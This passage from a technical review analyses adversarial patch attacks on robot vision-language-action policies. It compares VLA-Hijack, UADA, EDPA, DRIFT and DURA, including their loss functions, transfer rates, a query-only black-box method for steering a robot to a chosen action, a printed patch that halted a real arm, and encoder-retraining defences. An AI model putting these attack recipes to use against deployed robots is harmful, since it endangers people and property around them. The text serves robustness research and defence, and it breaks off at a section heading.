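An EDPA patch might also come to look like an arm for a simpler reason. EDPA's contrastive loss rises when the tokens under the patch resemble tokens from other squares, and the attacker needs one patch that raises this loss in thousands of frames. The objects change from task to task but the arm is always there, so copying it would raise the loss in every frame, even if the encoder had never been trained on robot data. This reasoning doesn't apply to UADA, whose loss depends only on actions, so UADA's arm-like patches are better evidence that the policy relies on the arm.

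Lu and colleagues' UPA-RFAS patches don't look like arms. The researchers agree that UADA patches closely resemble a gripper, whether made on simulated or real recordings, and describe TMA patches as more abstract. They interpret the resemblance as overfitting to the surrogate, which makes a patch transfer badly, and think their own patch transfers better partly because it avoids this overfitting. UPA-RFAS does attack image tokens, but its contrastive loss compares whole images with each other and doesn't reward making one square resemble another. The difference in appearance may therefore come from the losses rather than the policies.

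All these groups judged the resemblance by eye. A patch that looks abstract to a person could still produce arm-like tokens.

### How VLA-Hijack replaces the arm

Fu and colleagues based an attack, VLA-Hijack, on the explanation that the weakness is learned from robot data. They argue that a policy has to locate its own arm in the image before it can plan a movement, and that policies learn to do this whatever their action format. VLA-Hijack therefore tries to suppress the features of the real arm and give the patch arm-like features.

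To suppress the real arm, the attacker first needs to know which squares matter. VLA-Hijack takes the attention weights from the last layer of the vision encoder, adds them up over all heads, and gives square $i$ a weight

$$W_i = 1 + 2\,\frac{S_i - S_{min}}{S_{max} - S_{min}}$$

where $S_i$ is the attention on that square (the paper adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero). The least attended square gets a weight of 1 and the most attended a weight of 3. The attacker then minimises the weighted average similarity between the clean tokens $z_i$ and the patched tokens $z'_i$:

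$$L_{suppress} = \frac{\sum_i W_i\cos(z'_i, z_i)}{\sum_i W_i}$$

Suppose an image has three squares, showing the arm (weight 3), an eggplant (weight 2) and bare table (weight 1). Without a patch, the loss is 1. If the patch lowers the similarity of the arm token to 0.2 and leaves the others alone, the loss falls to (3 × 0.2 + 2 + 1) / 6 = 0.6. The same change to the table token lowers it only to 0.87. The attacker therefore gains more by disturbing the arm, whereas without the weights both changes would lower the loss equally.

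The attacker also pulls the tokens under the patch towards an arm, with two kinds of target. One is a set of word vectors for "robot", "arm", "hand", "claw" and "end-effector". For each token under the patch, the loss uses only the few words that already match it best, so the attacker doesn't have to fit all five at once. The other target comes from a picture. A segmentation model, SAM 3, outlines the arm in a clean frame, and the attacker averages the image tokens inside the outline into one vector $r$. With $\Omega$ for the set of squares under the patch, the loss is

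$$L_{vis} = 1 - \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{j\in\Omega}\cos(z'_j, r)$$

The attacker minimises $L_{suppress}$ plus 0.2 times one of the two arm losses, switching arm losses every five steps. Fu and colleagues say that using both at once pulls the pixels in conflicting directions. On four versions of UniVLA, the failure rate was 74.25% with switching and 66.25% without it. Each figure comes from 400 attempts, so the difference is probably real. Raising the weight from 0.2 to 0.3 gave 70.00%, a difference that could be chance, so the exact weight matters less.

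The resulting patches show joints, metallic textures and gripper shapes. This adds nothing to the evidence from UADA and EDPA, because the attack explicitly targets arm-like features.

In the most revealing test, removing the suppression loss cut the failure rate on UniVLA almost to the level of the weak baselines, while removing either arm target lowered it less. A patch that only imitates an arm therefore transfers poorly. The suppression loss is very close to ADVLA's loss, which has no term for arms and differs only in taking its weights from the encoder's attention instead of an outline of the arm.

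Even an encoder without robot training might attend to the arm. Bu, Yang and colleagues (2025) chose DINOv2 features for *UniVLA* partly because the features are object-centric, and the arm is usually the largest object in view. Running VLA-Hijack with equal weights on all squares would show how much the focus on the arm adds, but the ablation study removed only whole losses.

### Transfer by policy family

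Fu and colleagues' main transfer result is an average failure rate of 63.68% over twelve victims, four LIBERO versions each of OpenVLA, UniVLA and CronusVLA. They made the patch on the general OpenVLA with real recordings of a WidowX arm from BridgeData, while the victims controlled a simulated Franka arm. Failure rates differ greatly between the three families. Each figure below is a failure rate in percent, averaged over four versions with 500 attempts each.

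| Victim family | Clean | Noise patch | Plain picture of an arm | VLA-Hijack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 25.6 | 31.9 | 50.1 | 99.8 |
| UniVLA | 5.1 | 6.9 | 10.3 | 73.5 |
| CronusVLA | 8.3 | 9.6 | 10.0 | 17.8 |
| All twelve | 13.0 | 16.1 | 23.5 | 63.7 |

VLA-Hijack beat the noise patch by 68 points on OpenVLA, 67 on UniVLA and 8 on CronusVLA. The average of 63.68% is not representative of any of the three families. UniVLA's average also combines an Object version that failed every time with a Goal version that failed only 17.8% of the time.

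The comparison with older attacks is less reliable. In this test, UADA, UPA and TMA patches made on real recordings averaged only 18 to 21% failure across all victims, no better than the plain picture of an arm. One UADA variant caused 36% failure on the four OpenVLA versions. UADA's designers had reported near-total failure for patches made and tested in the same way, so Fu and colleagues probably ran it under less favourable conditions.

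Transfer also works in the opposite direction. Patches made on the four UniVLA versions caused average failure rates of 78 to 96% on OpenVLA, but only 14 to 19% on CronusVLA. UniVLA outputs codes that summarise how a scene changes over about a second, and a small decoder turns them into movements. This action format is very different from OpenVLA's, so the patches must exploit something before the action head.

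To make UniVLA comparable with OpenVLA, Bu and colleagues built it on the same version of Prismatic, so the two policies start from the same encoders. They then trained UniVLA on recordings of many robots and videos of people for about 960 GPU-hours, compared with 21,500 for OpenVLA. The shorter training may have left UniVLA's encoders closer to the public ones, though nobody seems to have measured this.

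CronusVLA is more closely related to OpenVLA than its results suggest. In *CronusVLA*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) start from existing vision-language models, including Prismatic, and first train them on robot data to output action tokens in 256 bins, as OpenVLA does. A second stage teaches the policy to combine features from several past frames, which a new decoder turns into continuous movements. CronusVLA comes in two sizes, with language models of 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, and Fu and colleagues don't say which one they attacked.

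If it was the larger one, CronusVLA probably descends from the same SigLIP and DINOv2 encoders as the other two families. It would then have both suspected sources of the weakness, public encoders and robot training, yet the patch barely affects it. Neither source would be enough to predict which policies fail. The extra frames don't obviously protect it, because the patch appears in all of them. The new decoder may matter more, or the second training stage may have changed how the policy uses its image tokens.

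### A picture of an arm, and a second arm

Fu and colleagues tested an attack that needs no optimisation, putting an ordinary picture of a robot arm in the scene instead of a patch. OpenVLA's failure rate on the Spatial suite rose from 16.0% to 66.2%, compared with 26.8% for a noise patch. With 500 attempts per figure, this difference can't be chance. Optimised pixels might exploit an obscure quirk of the encoder, but an ordinary picture doesn't, so this is strong evidence that OpenVLA depends on what an arm looks like.

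The effect was much smaller elsewhere. OpenVLA failed 44.4% of the time on Object with the arm picture, compared with 27.4% with noise. On Long the figures were 60.8% and 48.6%, and on Goal 28.8% and 24.6%. The arm picture had hardly any effect on UniVLA and CronusVLA in most suites. This counts against the claim that all policies rely on recognising their own arm, particularly for UniVLA, which optimised patches break so easily.

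A noise patch hides as much of the scene as the picture does, but it isn't a recognisable object. The test also lacks a control picture of another object, such as a toaster or a mug, which would have shown whether OpenVLA reacts to arms or to any unfamiliar object.

Wang, Li and Xu added a whole second robot arm to the camera image. The table shows success rates in percent, from 100 attempts per suite.

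| Suite | OpenVLA, clean | OpenVLA, second arm | π0, clean | π0, second arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 78 | 6 | 95 | 59 |
| Object | 73 | 7 | 95 | 61 |
| Goal | 68 | 2 | 93 | 36 |
| Long | 53 | 1 | 85 | 25 |

OpenVLA almost never succeeded, and π0's average success rate fell from 92% to about 45%. In the same study, this unoptimised arm harmed π0 more than EDPA or UPA-RFAS did, and only VLA-Hijack did more harm.

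π0's proprioception may help it to tell the two arms apart. A second arm is presumably larger than a patch and may hide objects, and without a test of some other object of the same size and shape, we can't say how much of the damage comes from the arm's appearance. It is also an ordinary sight in a workshop with two robots.

Both tests concern the whole policy, so they show that its movements depend on how an arm looks, but not that this dependence is in the encoder. SigLIP learned from captioned web images and may have represented robot arms distinctly before any robot training. The language model could then have learned during robot training to use those features to find the gripper. In that case, the policy would have inherited the ability to recognise arms but learned to rely on it from robot data.

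### Where the image tokens place the robot

To see what a patch does to the encoder's picture of the robot, Wang, Li and Xu built maps of "robot-likeness". They took 1,000 clean frames per suite and used the robot's joint positions and the camera's calibration to work out which squares showed the wrist, palm and gripper. From the image tokens of those squares they calculated a mean $\mu_R$ and a covariance $\Sigma_R$, which describes how the tokens vary around the mean. They did the same for the background squares. For any new token $z$, the squared distance to the robot group is

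$$D_R(z) = (z-\mu_R)^{\top}\,\Sigma_R^{-1}\,(z-\mu_R)$$

This is the Mahalanobis distance, which gives less weight to deviations in directions where the group varies more. A token's robot-likeness is $D_B - D_R$, where $D_B$ is its distance to the background group.

Suppose each token is a single number, robot tokens average 2, background tokens average 0, and both groups have a variance of 1. A token of 1.5 has a distance of 0.25 to the robot group and 2.25 to the background group, so its score is 2.25 − 0.25 = 2. A token of 0 scores 0 − 4 = −4. Wang, Li and Xu then convert the scores for all image squares into shares that add up to one, which gives a map of where the robot seems to be.

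On clean images, the high scores fall on the real arm. With a UADA patch, most image tokens hardly change, but the squares under the patch become strongly robot-like, as if there were a second robot in the scene. UPA-RFAS patches have a similar effect. This matters for the disagreement about looks, because a patch that Lu and colleagues describe as free of object mimicry still produces tokens that resemble the robot's. VLA-Hijack instead sharply lowers the scores at the real arm and changes tokens across the whole image, perhaps because suppressing only the arm is difficult.

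The scores are relative, so a token can score high without closely resembling a robot. In the example above, a token of 10 is far from both the robot group (a distance of 64) and the background group (100), but it scores 36, much higher than a typical robot token. An optimised patch may well produce tokens unlike anything in the training data. The maps would be more convincing if they also showed the distance to the robot group on its own.

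The maps also come from encoders that robot training had already changed. Wang, Li and Xu could draw the same maps with the public SigLIP and DINOv2. If those encoders also represented a UADA patch made on OpenVLA as similar to a robot, the patch's effect would rely on something the encoders learned before robot training.

### Which results separate the two accounts

Many of the results would look the same on either account. The table sorts the main ones.

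| Result | Inherited account | Learned account |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on image tokens alone make policies fail | Fits | Fits |
| A linear map explains about 65% of the variance between two policies' image features | Fits | Fits |
| Patches transfer between OpenVLA and UniVLA | Fits, since both descend from Prismatic | Fits, since both trained on robot recordings |
| Patches made on Prismatic keep some effect on OpenVLA and UniVLA | Fits | Hard to explain |
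| The effect of such patches is modest | Suggests that robot training changed the weakness | Fits |
| A picture of an arm or a second arm disrupts OpenVLA | Hard to explain | Fits |
| A picture of an arm barely affects UniVLA and CronusVLA | Says little | Counts against a dependence common to all policies |

The most useful test is to compare how well patches made on Prismatic, OpenVLA's ancestor, and patches made on UniVLA, its sibling, work on OpenVLA. If the weakness came only from the public encoders, both should work about equally well, since all three models contain descendants of the same encoders. But the vision attack that Pang and colleagues made on Prismatic beat a noise patch by only 13.5 points on OpenVLA, while the patches Fu and colleagues made on UniVLA beat noise by 46 to 64 points. Robot training therefore seems to give OpenVLA and UniVLA a shared weakness that Prismatic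 lacks or has only in a milder form.

But the two groups used different attacks, and Pang and colleagues placed their patches at random positions. A noise patch alone made UniVLA fail 32% of the time in their tests and 7% of the time in Fu and colleagues' tests, so the test conditions must have been very different. Pang and colleagues' attack also has no term for arms, which could explain part of the gap even if the surrogates don't differ.

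One experiment would remove most of these problems. Prismatic has the same encoders, projector design and word vectors as OpenVLA, so an attacker could run VLA-Hijack on it with the same robot frames and test the patch on the same twelve victims. If the patch did about as much damage as one made on OpenVLA, most of the weakness would have been there before robot training. If it did little more damage than a noise patch, the case that the weakness is learned from robot data would be much stronger.

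## Does the failure start in the encoder or after it?

A patch can affect the robot only through the vision encoder, because no later part of the policy receives the camera image. Every successful patch therefore changes the image tokens, so finding changed tokens after an attack is little evidence of where the failure started. The encoder may have changed the tokens much more than a small sticker should, or it may have changed them modestly and the language model or action head amplified the change too much.

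Suppose the later stages multiply any shift in the tokens by a fixed gain, and the robot fails when the error in its movement exceeds 8. The patch shifts the tokens by 20 in a policy with a gain of 0.5, and by 2 in a policy with a gain of 5. The error is 10 in both, so both robots fail, and a benchmark such as LIBERO gives them the same failure rate.

A real policy can't strongly amplify every shift in the encoder's output, or a change of lighting would make it fail too. If the later stages overreact, it must be to shifts in particular directions that ordinary images rarely produce. OpenVLA fails under both VLA-Hijack, whose patch changes tokens across the whole image, and UADA, whose patch mostly changes the tokens near it.

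Researchers have approached the question in three ways. They disturb the tokens without regard to the robot's actions to see whether that alone causes failure. They look for attacks that still work when important tokens stay intact. They also retrain only the encoder to see whether the failure goes away.

### Are disturbed image tokens enough?

Shifting the tokens after the projector is enough to make OpenVLA fail. EDPA, from Xu and colleagues, and ADVLA, from Zhang and colleagues, are optimised only to change these tokens, and each can make OpenVLA fail every task. But both attacks push the tokens as far as they can, so we can't tell from their success how small a shift would have been enough.

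π0 can keep working when its features are far from normal. Wang, Li and Xu tested several existing attack detectors, including Deep kNN, which flags a frame when its features lie far from those of ordinary frames. The detection score below is the chance that an attacked frame looks more abnormal than a clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Both columns are averages over the four LIBERO suites.

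| Image given to π0 | Detection score of Deep kNN | Success rate of π0 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 92 |
| EDPA patch | 1.000 | 82 |
| UPA-RFAS patch | 0.998 | 76 |
| VLA-Hijack patch | 1.000 | 21 |
| Second robot arm | 0.713 | 45 |

Frames with an EDPA patch were as easy to detect as frames with a VLA-Hijack patch, but π0 still completed most tasks under EDPA. The second arm was the hardest to detect and did more harm than EDPA. So the abnormality of the features is a poor predictor of the damage. The detection scores for the two patches are too close to 1 to show which one moved the features further, and Wang, Li and Xu don't specify which layer's features the detector used. Even so, a shift well outside the normal range doesn't by itself make π0 fail.

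The second arm also shows that a policy can fail without a faulty encoder. The arm is really in the picture, so an encoder that represents it accurately is working correctly. If the policy then moves the robot as if the wrong arm were its own, the error occurs after the encoder.

Similar evidence comes from a vision-language model that doesn't control a robot. In *Corrupted but Correct*, Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026) faintly altered 200 photographs to make Qwen2.5-VL describe each as "A coconut." They then read the model's internal vectors as if they were its final output, a technique called the logit lens, to see where "coconut" ranked among the 152,064 entries in the vocabulary. Compared with its rank for clean images, the word was 5,724 places higher just before the language model on the 38 images where the attack worked best, and 3,619 places higher on a sample of those that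 resisted it. In the last layer, it was 3,754 places higher in the first group but 1,580 places lower in the second. The two groups separated around layers 15 to 18 of 28.

Arokiaraj and colleagues conclude that the encoder corrupts all images about equally and the language model decides the outcome. Their data support this only weakly. The gap between 5,724 and 3,619 is not small, and they had sorted the images partly by how well an attack on the encoder alone had worked. A simple classifier could also distinguish the groups using the vectors entering the language model, though they warn this result may be partly circular. They also report that "coconut" ranked 3,488th after the word "A" for every image, clean or altered. Two hundred different photographs should produce some variation, so that measurement may not have depended on the image.

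### Keeping the arm's tokens intact

An image attack on OpenVLA must change at least one image token, because otherwise the rest of the model would receive the same input and output the same movement. The useful question is how little the tokens have to change, and which ones.

The closest experiment is the one in which Wang, Li and Xu added a penalty to UADA for changing the tokens that show the robot, and the attack weakened to about the strength of a noise patch as the penalty grew. With $M$ for the set of squares that show the wrist, palm and gripper, the attacker minimises

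$$L = L_{UADA} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{k\in M}\frac{\|z'_k - z_k\|^2}{\|z_k\|^2}\right]$$

where $z_k$ is a clean token, $z'_k$ is the same token with the patch in view, and the average is over the training frames. If a token changes from (3, 4) to (3, 0), the squared change is 16 and the squared length is 25, so the token adds 0.64 to the penalty before averaging. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much the attacker has to care about this.

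The result suggests that UADA has to change how the encoder represents the arm. This is surprising, because UADA patches also produce robot-like tokens in the squares they cover, which the penalty still allows. Perhaps small changes to the real arm's tokens matter more than the robot-like tokens in the patch. Wang, Li and Xu also tried penalizing robot-like tokens far from the real arm, and this weakened the attack in the same way. UADA may therefore need both effects, or any strong constraint may disrupt the search for an effective patch.

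The experiment covers one model (OpenVLA), one suite (Spatial) and one attack. OpenVLA gets its arm's position only from the image, so a policy with proprioception might respond differently. The experiment also doesn't distinguish a large shift in the encoder's output from an overreaction in the later stages, since even a small change to the arm's tokens could have caused the failures. A better test would limit the attack patch to moving the tokens no further than a noise patch does. If the policy still failed, the later stages would be overreacting.

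### How a flow-matching policy chooses a movement

The best case for a weakness after the encoder comes from π0 and π0.5. Their action expert uses flow matching, which turns random noise into a movement in small steps. During training, the developers mix a correct sequence of movements $A$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$A^{\tau} = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\epsilon$$

At $\tau = 0$ the mixture is pure noise, and at $\tau = 1$ it is the correct movement. The velocity, $A - \epsilon$, is the direction from the noise to the movement. The network learns to predict the velocity from the mixture, the camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint positions.

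When the robot is working, the policy starts from fresh noise and takes ten steps. At each one it predicts a velocity $v$ and moves a tenth of the way along it:

$$A^{\tau+0.1} = A^{\tau} + 0.1\,v(A^{\tau}, o)$$

where $o$ stands for everything the policy observes.

If a movement consists of a single number, with noise of −0.4 and a correct value of 0.6, the right velocity is 1 over ten time steps of 0.1. If a patch raises the velocity to 3 in the first step only, the policy reaches −0.1 instead of −0.3. It then ends at 0.8 if it continues at a velocity of 1, or at 0.6 if it slows to about 0.78. If the wrong position raises the later velocities to 1.5, it ends at 1.25. Whether the action expert corrects an early error, leaves it unchanged or enlarges it depends on what the network has learned.

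### DRIFT attacks the first step

Tae and Lee (2026), in *DRIFT*, optimised a patch against that first step. They call the apparent robustness of flow-matching policies "largely illusory" and think that earlier attacks failed because they ignored how these policies produce movements. The attacker maximises

$$L_{DRIFT} = \mathbb{E}\,\|v(\epsilon, o^{+}) - v(\epsilon, o)\|^2$$

where $o^{+}$ is the observation with the patch in view. This needs gradients through the whole policy, but for only one of the ten steps. Only the optimisation concentrates on that step, since the finished patch stays in the image for all ten.

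They made the patch using 696 wrist-camera frames from the Spatial suite and pasted it over the gripper at the bottom of the wrist image. For π0 it was 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of the image. They tested it on all four suites, with 100 attempts per suite and three random seeds. The table gives the share of tasks that each patch made the policy fail, counting only tasks it could otherwise complete, and how much the patch changed the policy's movements, as a percentage of the largest possible change.

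| Patch | π0, tasks broken (%) | π0, change in movement (%) | π0.5, tasks broken (%) | π0.5, change in movement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 3.7 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 2.7 |
| UADA | 13.2 | 4.3 | 30.5 | 3.9 |
| EDPA | 25.3 | 5.4 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| DRIFT | 99.8 | 8.5 | 99.3 | 20.0 |

All patches on π0.5 were 64 by 64 pixels. The EDPA patch on π0 was also that size because EDPA didn't work at the smaller size. DRIFT clearly breaks both policies. On π0, it changed the movements only modestly more than EDPA did but made four times as many tasks fail. The average change doesn't show which part of the movement went wrong. In all five episodes Tae and Lee examined, the attacked robot closed its gripper within seven steps, whereas the unattacked robot closed it at about step 46. The gripper is one of seven values, so getting it completely wrong would add only about 14% to the average.

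Tae and Lee found that a patch optimised against any one of the first six steps broke nearly every task, while one optimised against any of the last four broke almost none. Attacking several early steps together was less effective, breaking 77.5% of tasks for the first three steps and 79.7% for the first five. The pixel changes that most disturb the first step partly oppose those that most disturb the last, so their gradients partly cancel when added. In a separate test, removing the conflicting part of each gradient raised the share of tasks broken from 77% to 100% for the five-step attack, but only from 15% to 31% for the ten-step attack.

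This may be why UADA did badly, since Tae and Lee's version backpropagates through all ten steps. On the Object suite, UADA broke an average of 33% of π0.5's tasks, with a standard deviation of 47 points. One patch that broke every task and two that broke none would give almost exactly those figures. So the action-level loss can probably find a patch that disables π0.5, but not reliably.

### Does DRIFT locate the weakness in the action head?

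DRIFT shows that flow matching doesn't protect a policy from an attacker who has its weights. It gives less evidence about where the failure starts. The attacker's goal doesn't identify the weak stage, because the gradient passes from the action expert back through the encoder to the pixels, and the resulting patch might exploit any stage along the way. Tae and Lee don't report how far the patch moves the image tokens.

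One of their experiments does isolate the action expert, by using the patched image at a single step and the clean image at all the others. An error introduced early first shrank and then grew about threefold, although the images were clean by then. So the action expert can enlarge an error even after the encoder's input is clean. But they measured the velocity, not whether the robot still failed, so a single corrupted step may not be enough to make it fail.

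Pang and colleagues suggested that repeated refinement smooths a disturbance away. In this experiment the early error does shrink, as they would expect, but the reduction doesn't last. Tae and Lee also found a sharp threshold when they limited how far each pixel could differ from plain grey. The patch broke at most 8% of tasks when the limit was 5% of the full range or less, and 97% when it was 10%. That would fit a policy that corrects small errors and compounds larger ones, although the correction could happen in any stage, or in the robot's later movements.

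Other results point to the stages before the action expert. On one task, Tae and Lee measured how much of the attention from the instruction word "bowl" went to the image squares under the patch. The share was 1.7% without the patch, below the 3.5% expected by chance, and 28–33% with it. Instruction words and image tokens interact before the action expert uses them, so the patch had already disturbed the policy's representation of the scene by that stage. The comparison did not include a noise patch.

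The early closing of the gripper might have a similar cause. The patch covers the gripper in the wrist image, where a held object would appear. A policy that mistakes the patch for a held object might well close the gripper and continue with the task. Tae and Lee don't test this explanation, but if it is right, the action expert is responding appropriately to an incorrect representation of the scene.

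The embedding-level comparison is also narrow. Tae and Lee patched only the wrist image and gave EDPA 500 optimisation steps, while Xu and colleagues had used up to 50,000. They also didn't test VLA-Hijack, which, like EDPA, ignores the robot's actions but does far more harm to π0. π0 is therefore vulnerable both to attacks on its image tokens and to attacks on its action generation.

DRIFT patches also transfer badly. A 64-pixel patch made on π0 broke 8.9% of π0.5's tasks, barely more than random pixels did, and a patch made on π0.5 broke 24.7% of π0's. So DRIFT mostly doesn't exploit a flaw that both policies kept from PaliGemma, the model they were built on. The weakness it exploits could be in the action experts or in changes that robot training made to each encoder.

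### The same ancestor with different action heads

Comparing policies that share an encoder but not an action head would help show whether the failure starts in the encoder or after it. The nearest published comparison is in *RobustVLA* (2025), which tested π0 against π0-fast. Both start from the same pretrained vision-language model, but π0-fast outputs its movements as tokens, as OpenVLA does. π0 did better at nearly every level of noise, and its lead grew with stronger noise. *RobustVLA* attributes this to how π0 generates actions.

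The two policies were at best similar up to the action head. Each policy's developers trained the shared model further, and the different action formats would have changed it in different ways. The noise was also random, and DRIFT shows that results from random noise predict little about optimised patches. A cleaner experiment would freeze one trained encoder, train two action heads on top of it and attack both.

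Pang and colleagues offer evidence that disturbances can also arise inside the language model. They argue that the visual evidence for a named object, colour or position is absent from the projector's output and emerges only in the language model's middle layers. They also observed that the pixel changes that disturb the projector's output are largely independent of those that weaken this later evidence, so an attacker could damage the middle layers without changing the early tokens much. But designing their patch to weaken this evidence as well did little extra harm to OpenVLA.

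### What a repair can prove

Even if retraining the encoder alone removed the failure, that wouldn't show that the encoder caused it. In the invented policies, halving the shift from 20 to 10 lowers the first policy's error to 5, and halving the shift from 2 to 1 does the same for the second. Both robots now succeed, although the second policy's problem was its high gain. A successful repair shows developers where they can fix a policy, but not where the fault began. The same limit applies to the result from Xu and colleagues, who removed part of OpenVLA's failure by retraining only its encoder.

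Developers can also intervene later. *FailPatch* (2026), which doesn't involve adversarial patches, corrects a policy's internal states when an ordinary failure seems to be starting. The researchers trained simple classifiers to recognise the start of a failure from different parts of the policy. The classifiers worked best on the hidden states that produce the actions, with a balanced accuracy of 74%, and did worse on the frozen visual features. These hidden states come after the visual features and combine them with other information, so the result doesn't show that the failures started there.

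Part of the damage lies outside the policy. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed the patch partway through a task and measured whether the robot recovered in the remaining time. It recovered in only 7.7% of cases, although its view was clean again, presumably because the arm or the objects were by then in positions from which the policy couldn't complete the task. A small add-on trained on such situations raised recovery to 47.4% if it took over promptly. A failure rate therefore reflects both the errors a patch causes while it is in view and the policy's inability to recover from them.

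A more direct method is activation patching. A researcher runs the model on a clean and a corrupted input, then reruns the corrupted input with one internal value from the clean run put in, and checks how much of the correct output returns. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) uses this method to study how a flow-matching policy follows language. Nobody seems to have used it on a robot policy under a patch attack, and Arokiaraj and colleagues couldn't make it work on their captioning model.

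Replacing only the image tokens under the patch, or only those of the real arm, with their clean values after OpenVLA's projector would show which changes matter. Replacing all the image tokens there would restore the output by construction, so we would learn nothing from it. Swapping in clean values at each layer of the language model would show where the error becomes too large to undo. This needs a separate run of the model for every layer and position, which takes a lot of compute but is feasible for a few hundred frames.

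### Choosing the robot's movement

EDPA and ADVLA don't let the attacker choose what the robot does when it fails. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents DURA, a targeted attack in which the attacker picks an action, such as standing still or moving forward, and optimises a patch to produce it.

DURA starts from an ordinary picture, adds some noise and uses a pretrained image generator to remove the noise in 200 small steps. After each step, the attacker changes the picture slightly to bring the robot's action closer to the target. The method also repeatedly moves the picture back towards what the generator would have produced without an attack, so the patch looks more like a normal image than UADA's or TMA's patches do.

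An attacker who has the policy's weights computes the nudge from gradients. Without the weights, the attacker can estimate it by testing many random variations of the picture:

$$g = \frac{c}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(L_k - b)\,\epsilon_k$$

Here $\epsilon_k$ is the $k$-th random variation, the loss $L_k$ measures how far the policy's action is from the target under that variation, $b$ is a baseline such as the average loss, and $c$ is a constant set by the noise level. Variations whose loss is above the baseline pull $g$ towards them, and the attacker changes the picture in the opposite direction. Han and colleagues used 2,048 queries for each of 100 updates, or about 205,000 per patch. The attacker needs no knowledge of the encoder, but must be able to feed images to the policy and read its exact actions.

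On OpenVLA, DURA caused 100% failure with access to the weights and 86% without it, compared with 39.5% for an ordinary picture in the same place. Han and colleagues also measured control by counting how often the robot's action matched the target. It matched in 82.0% of steps with the weights, 67.3% without them, and 25.0% with no patch. They take this as proof that the optimisation caused the robot to freeze, but they didn't include an ordinary picture in this comparison, and one might also make the robot hesitate. Each figure comes from a single run of 100 attempts per suite.

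A printed DURA patch stopped a real Franka arm as it was putting a slice of bread in a basket. The arm resumed when someone removed the patch and stopped again when they put it back. This is one demonstration without success rates, but it contrasts with the lasting damage that Wu and colleagues measured, probably because an arm that stands still doesn't knock anything out of place.

An attacker with only the encoder can't get this kind of control directly. They could try to make the tokens resemble those of another scene and guess what the robot would do there, but they would need to see the policy's actions to check the guess.

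## Can the encoder be repaired, or its errors caught?

Developers can defend a robot without first establishing where the failure starts. They can retrain the encoder so that a patch changes its output less, or leave its weights unchanged and check whether its output is plausible while the robot is running. Researchers have tried both. The retrained encoders seem to resist attacks less well when the attacker has a copy of them.

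### Retraining the encoder to ignore patches

Xu and colleagues, who designed EDPA, also proposed a repair. They keep the policy's encoder and projector as a frozen reference and retrain a copy to match it. With $E_0$ for the reference, $E$ for the copy, $v$ for a clean image and $v'$ for the same image with a patch, the retraining minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha_2\,\|E(v)-E_0(v)\|^2 + (1-\alpha_2)\,\|E(v')-E_0(v)\|^2\right]$$

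The first term keeps the copy's output for a clean image close to the reference's, and the second pulls its output for the attacked image toward that same reference output. Xu and colleagues set $\alpha_2$ to 0.5, so both terms count equally. Suppose a reference token is (3, 4), and the copy gives (3, 3.8) for the clean image and (1, 4) for the attacked one. The squared differences are 0.04 and 4, so the loss is 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.02, and training mostly corrects the output for the attacked image.

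Xu and colleagues generate the patches by running EDPA during the retraining. They use every intermediate patch as well as the finished one, and restart from random pixels every 1,000 steps so that the encoder doesn't just learn to ignore one pattern.

The policy can use the retrained encoder without further training because both terms have the same target, the reference encoder's clean tokens. The language model and action head learned to work with those tokens, and the new encoder produces nearly the same ones. The method is weaker when the patch covers an important object, because the encoder then has to produce the tokens of something it can't see. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that such occlusion could harm the method.

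Researchers had already hardened CLIP in much the same way. FARE, the attack-resistant copy that Mei and colleagues used, was trained to keep its output for a disturbed picture close to the original encoder's output for the clean one, so it could replace CLIP in existing vision-language models. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) keeps CLIP's original training objective and retrains only the vision encoder on attacked images. Retraining the text encoder as well made the results significantly worse. The suggested reason is that attacked images pass only through the vision encoder, so changing the rest of the model distorts it for no benefit. However, FARE was designed to resist faint changes to the whole picture, while a patch can use any colours in a small area.

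Xu and colleagues tested their repair on OpenVLA. The table gives average failure rates over the four LIBERO suites, in percent.

| Image | Original encoder | Retrained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 25.3 | 26.8 |
| Noise patch | 46.7 | 27.2 |
| UPA patch | 97.4 | 61.4 |
| EDPA patch | 100 | 65.8 |
| UADA patch | 97.4 | 78.3 |

The failure rate fell by 34.2 points under EDPA, 36.0 under UPA and 19.1 under UADA. Xu and colleagues report that it rose by 1.6 points on clean images, though their table gives about 1.5. That average includes increases of 3.8 points on Spatial and 5.3 on Object, and a decrease of 4.1 on Goal.

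After the repair, noise patches add less than half a percentage point to the policy's failure rate on clean images, but EDPA's optimised patches still add 39 points. On the Long suite, EDPA raises the repaired policy's failure rate from 49.0% to 91.2%. UADA is now the strongest attack overall, perhaps because the repair did not use patches of that kind.

### What happens when the attacker remakes the patch

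Xu and colleagues don't describe remaking their patches against the repaired encoder. A patch is fitted to the weights it was made on, and almost any change to those weights can weaken it. Patches made on the base OpenVLA lost about half of their advantage over noise on its LIBERO versions, although nobody had tried to make those versions resistant. Some of the 34.2 points may come from the same mismatch, and an attacker who gets the new encoder could remove that mismatch by running EDPA again.

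In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), who are not the group behind ADVLA, ran this test on OpenVLA-OFT. They applied the repair, then remade the EDPA patches for both cameras, again using 50,000 steps. On Goal, the unrepaired policy succeeded in 22.2% of attempts under attack. The repair raised this to 96.2% with the old patches and 85.4% with the remade ones. On Long, success rose from 10.0% to 85.2% with the old patches but only to 43.8% with the remade ones, so more than half of the apparent gain disappeared. The repair protects the policy, but tests with old patches exaggerate how much, particularly on long tasks.

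The same study also fills a gap in the evidence by comparing patches on one camera with patches on both. Without encoder repair, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on Goal was 88.8% with a patch on the main camera alone, 61.4% with one on the wrist camera alone, and 22.2% with patches on both. On Long, the rates were 68.4%, 48.2% and 10.0%. A clean second view therefore gives a lot of protection, and EDPA's large effects on this policy depend on patching both cameras.

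### SARF retrains the encoder to attend to the right places

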